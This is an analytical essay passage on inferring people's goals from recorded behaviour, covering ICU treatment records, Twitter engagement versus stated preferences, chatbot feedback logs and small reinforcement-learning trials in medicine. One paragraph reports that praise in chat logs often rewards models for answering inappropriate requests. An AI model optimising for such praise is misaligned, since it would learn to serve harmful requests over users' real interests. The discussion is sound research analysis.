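Social media companies record what people click on and how long they watch, and researchers collect logs of what people type to chatbots. Like treatment records, these logs can serve as evidence of what people want. The problems with clinical records suggest an argument for caution about all of them:

1. People's recorded actions depend on their goals, but also on their information, options, skill and habits.
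2. Records leave out some of these influences.
3. Held-out records, which researchers set aside to test a model, leave out the same influences. A model can therefore predict people's actions well and still be wrong about their goals.
4. A program that optimises an inferred goal creates situations that the record doesn't cover.

If these claims are true, an inferred goal can pass every test on the recorded behaviour and still lead to bad results when a program optimises it.

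Actions depend on more than goals. A doctor might withhold a vasopressor to avoid an irregular heart rhythm, because of a false belief about the drug, or because no infusion pump is free. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards implies that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves several explanations open.

Records vary in how much they leave out. A log of chess moves contains nearly everything the players could see on the board, while an intensive care record lacks much of what doctors notice at the bedside. Benac and colleagues point out that when similar patients in a record receive different treatments, analysts can blame either the doctors or the record, depending on which they trust more.

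The claim about held-out records is strongest when they come from the same place as the training data. In the earlier example of hidden severity, a model that gives every patient a 50% chance of treatment would be perfectly calibrated on new patients from the same hospital, even though it wrongly implies that the doctors were indifferent. Records from a second hospital could expose the problem. If 80% of its patients were severely ill and its doctors also treated 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, they would treat 74% of patients, not the predicted 50%. Researchers could tell from this gap that the model was missing something, but they couldn't tell from the gap alone that it was severity.

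Whether an optimised program goes beyond the recorded behaviour depends on how freely it can choose actions. A program that only reorders options people already choose between may stay close to recorded situations, but one that can pick any action may leave them, which makes the results hard to predict. In the ICU-Sepsis simulation, for example, the survival rate under random treatment could be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the assumptions about rare treatments.

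The argument therefore shows that an inferred goal can fail without warning, but not how often this happens.

### Records without outcomes

Clinical records differ from most other records of behaviour mainly in that they contain outcomes. Researchers know which patients died, so they can check at least some estimates. This is how we know that fitted Q-evaluation undervalued the doctors' policy by about 0.07 in Pei and colleagues' sepsis study. A purchase log doesn't record whether buyers were glad they bought something, so researchers who infer people's values from it usually have nothing like a death rate to check the result against.

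Some clinical problems matter less elsewhere, though. A social media company can show two versions of its feed to randomly chosen users, so it doesn't need to rely on the few past users who happened to see the right posts. Randomisation also prevents confounding, because no hidden factor can influence who sees which version. But the experiment compares the versions only on the reward the company chose to measure. If that reward is time spent, the company will reliably learn which version makes people stay longer, without learning which version they would rather have.

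### Engagement and stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people want what they engage with. At the time, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

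Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17).

Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. An analyst who took time spent as the goal would have concluded that users clearly preferred it. The survey suggests that this conclusion is roughly right for tweets in general, though much too strong, and that it is wrong for political tweets, a problem that an average over all tweets would have hidden.

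The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they answered questions about every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. They also judged tweets one at a time, so their answers don't show whether people would be happier with a different feed after a month.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, choosing the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore reinforce people's existing views, although the pool of tweets was small and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it.

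### A well-meaning platform

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that such results can arise even when a company aims only to benefit its users, not to raise advertising revenue. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

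In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the user still gets something out of the visit. Once this ends, further items have no value. There is also a probability $p$ that an item triggers an impulse to continue, and the user then moves on to the next item without deciding to. Each item has an average value of $\bar v$ while the user still benefits, and always costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items $L$ and the net value $U$ of a visit are then

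$$L=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad U=\frac{\bar v}{1-q}-W L$$

The first part of $L$ counts the items that benefit the user, and the second counts those viewed on impulse afterwards. If $\bar v$ is 2 and $W$ is 1, some possible results are:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
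| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

The second and third rows have the same average visit length, but one change helps users and the other harms them. A platform that measures only visit length would count both as equal improvements. With the content in the last row, users who foresee the result stay away altogether. Engagement on the platform would rise from 6 items to 9 and then suddenly fall to zero, so the warning would come only after users had been worse off for some time.

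Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore engagement, because longer visits are a good sign when content is more like salad than potato chips. They suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform distinguish the two kinds of content. Their model assumes that a user's considered preferences are the real ones and that impulses are obstacles. That is reasonable for people who regret how they spent an evening, but a log of the evening isn't enough to confirm it.

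### Feedback in chat logs

Conversations with chatbots seem to offer better evidence, because users often say what they think of an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of these conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

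Praise was a poor guide to good answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing. In LMSYS, some users praised a model to encourage it to help with harmful tasks. A program that treats praise as a reward would learn to give more of these answers.

Users' complaints are more informative, but using them to create training data had mixed results. Liu and colleagues asked a stronger model to write better answers that took the complaints into account, then trained other models on those answers. This helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

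They also compared the answers that used the user's complaint with ones that the stronger model wrote without seeing it. In LMSYS conversations, an automatic scorer preferred the answer that used the complaint in 19% of cases when the scorer didn't see the complaint, and in 48% when it did. So the feedback's apparent value depended heavily on whether the scorer saw the complaint, but the scorer didn't favour the answers that used the complaint in either case.

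Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is useful and that automatic scoring hides this. They took 500 difficult questions with good answers and had a model write four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping a cause with its effect. They asked two models to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without feedback on the error, and did the same with 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. Where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, they asked a stronger model which answer was better.

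| Setting | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only answer that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every setting, but in three of the four the judge failed to choose the corrected answer in almost half of the cases or more. (It could also declare a tie.)

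The results for planted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For real complaints, "fixed" means that a model classified the new answer as dealing with the complaint, which favours answers written with the complaint in view. The model's verdicts also agreed with human verdicts much less for real complaints (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for planted errors (0.81).

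The study supports the claim that a test can lack the same information as the data. Someone who ranked the larger model's answers by the judge's verdicts would conclude that feedback makes answers worse. Neither the judge nor the model that wrote the answers without feedback had access to what the user had noticed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that feedback often reflects one person's wishes. A model classed only 47.9% of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference that other users may not share. Researchers who combine such complaints into a single goal will mix up different people's goals, much as a single reward for sepsis mixes patients in comfort care with those doctors are trying to save.

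Recording more behaviour can help. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers to 1,336 questions. Using these signals to predict people's preferences raised a model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The researchers could measure this gain only because they had other evidence of which answers the workers preferred.

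### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a program can imitate people instead of optimising an inferred goal. It is then unlikely to move outside the situations in the record, and it doesn't need a model of why people act as they do. The severity example supports this reply. Copying the doctors' overall treatment rate would lose about 3 lives in every hundred patients, while choosing the treatment with the better recorded results would lose about 9.

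Imitation is therefore safer in that example, though it still does harm and can't improve on what doctors do. Its mistakes can also accumulate. Frost and colleagues point out that a program that divides a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions has many more chances to make an error, and each error can lead to an unfamiliar state where further errors are more likely. Imitation also loses its safety advantage if developers add a step that picks the highest-scoring of several imitated actions, because that step is a form of optimisation.

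Researchers can also ask people what they want. This is the strongest reply, because a direct answer can distinguish a goal from a habit or a false belief. When researchers asked Twitter users a simple question about each tweet, they found that engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

Asking people what they want also has limits. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have survey answers for more than a small share of what people see. People may also misjudge the consequences of what they ask for, and their answers may express prejudices that they would reject on reflection. Researchers still have to decide what to do when people's answers and actions conflict.

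Another reply is that language models already contain a lot of information about human motives. Behaviour alone can't rule out that a doctor wants patients to die and keeps failing, but a model trained on a wide range of text would reject that explanation at once. General knowledge can therefore supply many of the assumptions that the record lacks. In the experiment with planted errors, the larger model fixed 86% of the answers without any feedback from the user.

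The remaining cases are harder because the same gap in knowledge can affect both an answer and its evaluation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the larger model judge pairs of the smaller model's answers, in which only one answer had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it. A more capable model would probably miss fewer of these errors, but it still couldn't know that a user is vegan unless something in the conversation suggested it.

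Finally, some errors cancel. Suppose the inferred reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is the true reward plus an error $e(s,a)$. When a program compares two actions, only the difference between their errors matters:

$$\hat r(s,a_1)-\hat r(s,a_2)=r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_2)+\big[e(s,a_1)-e(s,a_2)\big]$$

If people linger longer on every post in the evening, the error is the same for every post, so their ranking doesn't change. Random errors also tend to average out over many people. But if people linger longer on posts that make them angry, the error depends on the action, and more data will not remove it. The Twitter results are consistent with this kind of error, because the algorithm did worst on political tweets, where the extra anger was greatest.

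These replies are good reasons to think inferred goals will often be useful. But asking people and drawing on a language model's general knowledge both add information from outside the record, so anyone who relies on these methods accepts that the record alone isn't enough.

### Testing an inferred goal

An easy way to test an evaluation method or an inferred goal is to score behaviour that everyone agrees is bad. In the sepsis studies, scoring policies that never treated anyone or chose treatments at random revealed faults in the evaluation. If a goal inferred from doctors' decisions gives a high score to leaving patients in severe shock untreated, the inferred goal is wrong. For a platform, researchers could build a feed from posts that users said they didn't want, and check that the inferred goal ranks it below an ordinary feed. Someone has to judge which behaviour is bad, but that is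 much easier than writing down everything people value. The test can only catch failures that somebody thought to include.

Simulators allow a more demanding test because researchers choose the true reward. They can simulate people who pursue this reward, hide some of what these people know from the algorithm, and have it infer the reward from their actions. They then train a program on the inferred reward and score it by the true one. Frost and colleagues' simulated insulin trial exposed over-optimistic estimates in a similar way. To test inferred goals, the simulated people should also have habits and false beliefs. If they behave exactly as the algorithm assumes, the test shows only that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true.

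Experts can also judge actions that nobody took. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking clinicians what would probably have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Their answers could fill gaps where the record has no examples, but simply adding them to the data can bias the estimate.

Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common. One always has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The record contains one patient of each kind, and both received drug A. An expert correctly says that the patient with a reward of 1 would have had the same reward on drug B. If researchers add this answer as a third patient, two-thirds of the patients in the data have a reward of 1, and the estimated value of a new policy becomes 2/3.

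Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the actual result and the expert's answers. For a single decision, each patient contributes

$$w^{a}\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}\,r+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a}w^{\tilde a}\,\frac{\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a\mid s)}\,g^{\tilde a}$$

Here $r$ is the reward after the actual treatment $a$, and $g^{\tilde a}$ is the expert's estimate for an untaken treatment $\tilde a$. The weights $w$ add up to 1 for each patient. For patients in a given state, $\pi_{b^+}$ is each treatment's share of the combined data. In the example, the first patient's weight is split equally between drugs A and B. For a policy that gives B to the first kind of patient and A to the second, the first patient contributes 0.5 × (1/0.5) × 1 = 1 and the second contributes 0. The average is 0.5, which is correct.

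The estimate is unbiased only if the experts are right on average. For a sequence of decisions, the experts also have to predict the total future reward if doctors followed the new policy from then on. This is hard to predict for a policy they may never have seen. In simulations, the method did better than ordinary importance sampling even when some answers were wrong or missing, but the simulations don't show whether clinicians can give good enough answers about real patients.

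Researchers inferring goals would benefit from asking experts separately what would have happened if someone had acted differently and how good or bad that outcome would have been. Suppose a vasopressor would have raised a patient's chance of survival, but a doctor thinks it would have lowered it. A single overall score would hide this mistake, but researchers could check the doctor's prediction against trial results.

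### Three trials with patients

None of these tests shows what happens when people use a program. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested their programs in a prospective human trial, two others had used a simulator, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on past records. All three trials were small, and their programs pursued rewards that researchers had chosen rather than goals inferred from clinicians' behaviour.

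Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China to train a program that recommends insulin doses. In one stage of the evaluation, three experts compared the program's plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which, and preferred the program's about 65% of the time. This is evidence that the plans were sensible, but not that patients would do better on them.

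In the trial, 16 patients followed the program's recommendations for five days under their doctors' supervision. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood glucose. However, the trial had no control group, and the patients were in hospital to improve their glucose control, so they would probably have improved under their doctors' usual care. The doctors also rejected about 10% of the recommendations. The trial shows that a supervised program can be practical over a few days, but it doesn't show that the program is better than a doctor.

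Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app that adjusts exercises and drinking habits for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. Sixteen men used it for three months. The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the median amount of urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. There was no control group, and the condition often improves within 3 to 12 months of surgery. Fan and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

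The app's reward resembles that of a social media platform. It rises when patients do their exercises, complete tasks and engage with the app, and it falls when the program changes its recommendations abruptly. Patients who use the app more may recover faster, or recovering patients may find it easier to keep using it. Because the study measured leaks separately from engagement, a larger trial with a control group could test whether optimizing for this reward helps patients recover.

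Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, had only four patients but a more informative design. Each patient had an implant that stimulates the brain to relieve tremor and slow movement. Standard devices stimulate at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects. The researchers trained programs to adjust the strength every two seconds, with the reward

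$$r_t=-\mathbf{1}[\beta_{t+1}\ge\xi]-0.3\,a_t$$

Here $\beta$ measures a type of brain activity that tends to increase with symptoms, $\xi$ is a threshold, and $a_t$ is the strength of stimulation as a fraction of the standard setting. The first term is −1 when the activity is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

During monthly visits, the researchers alternated sessions under the learned programs with sessions of standard stimulation. The programs used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy, and most symptom measures showed no significant difference. With so few patients and sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, this doesn't prove that the treatments work equally well. But the researchers also included some sessions with no stimulation, which they expected to work less well, and most measures did detect that difference.

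Gao and colleagues could also compare their off-policy estimates of six policies' values for each patient with the actual results in the clinic. A model that simulated the patient's responses generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. But the conditions were much easier than in sepsis. The early data came from a controller that chose the strength at random within safe limits, so no doctor's unrecorded judgement influenced the treatment, and a 20-minute session contained about 600 decisions.

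The actual results included three measures that the training reward left out because they were available only once per session. Patients rated their treatment from 1 to 10 and did a hand-movement test at the end of each session, and a watch measured their tremor throughout. Because the reward excluded these measures, they provided a partly independent check on whether the programs had been trained towards the right goal. A trial of an inferred goal could likewise ask people to rate the results and keep their ratings out of the training data.
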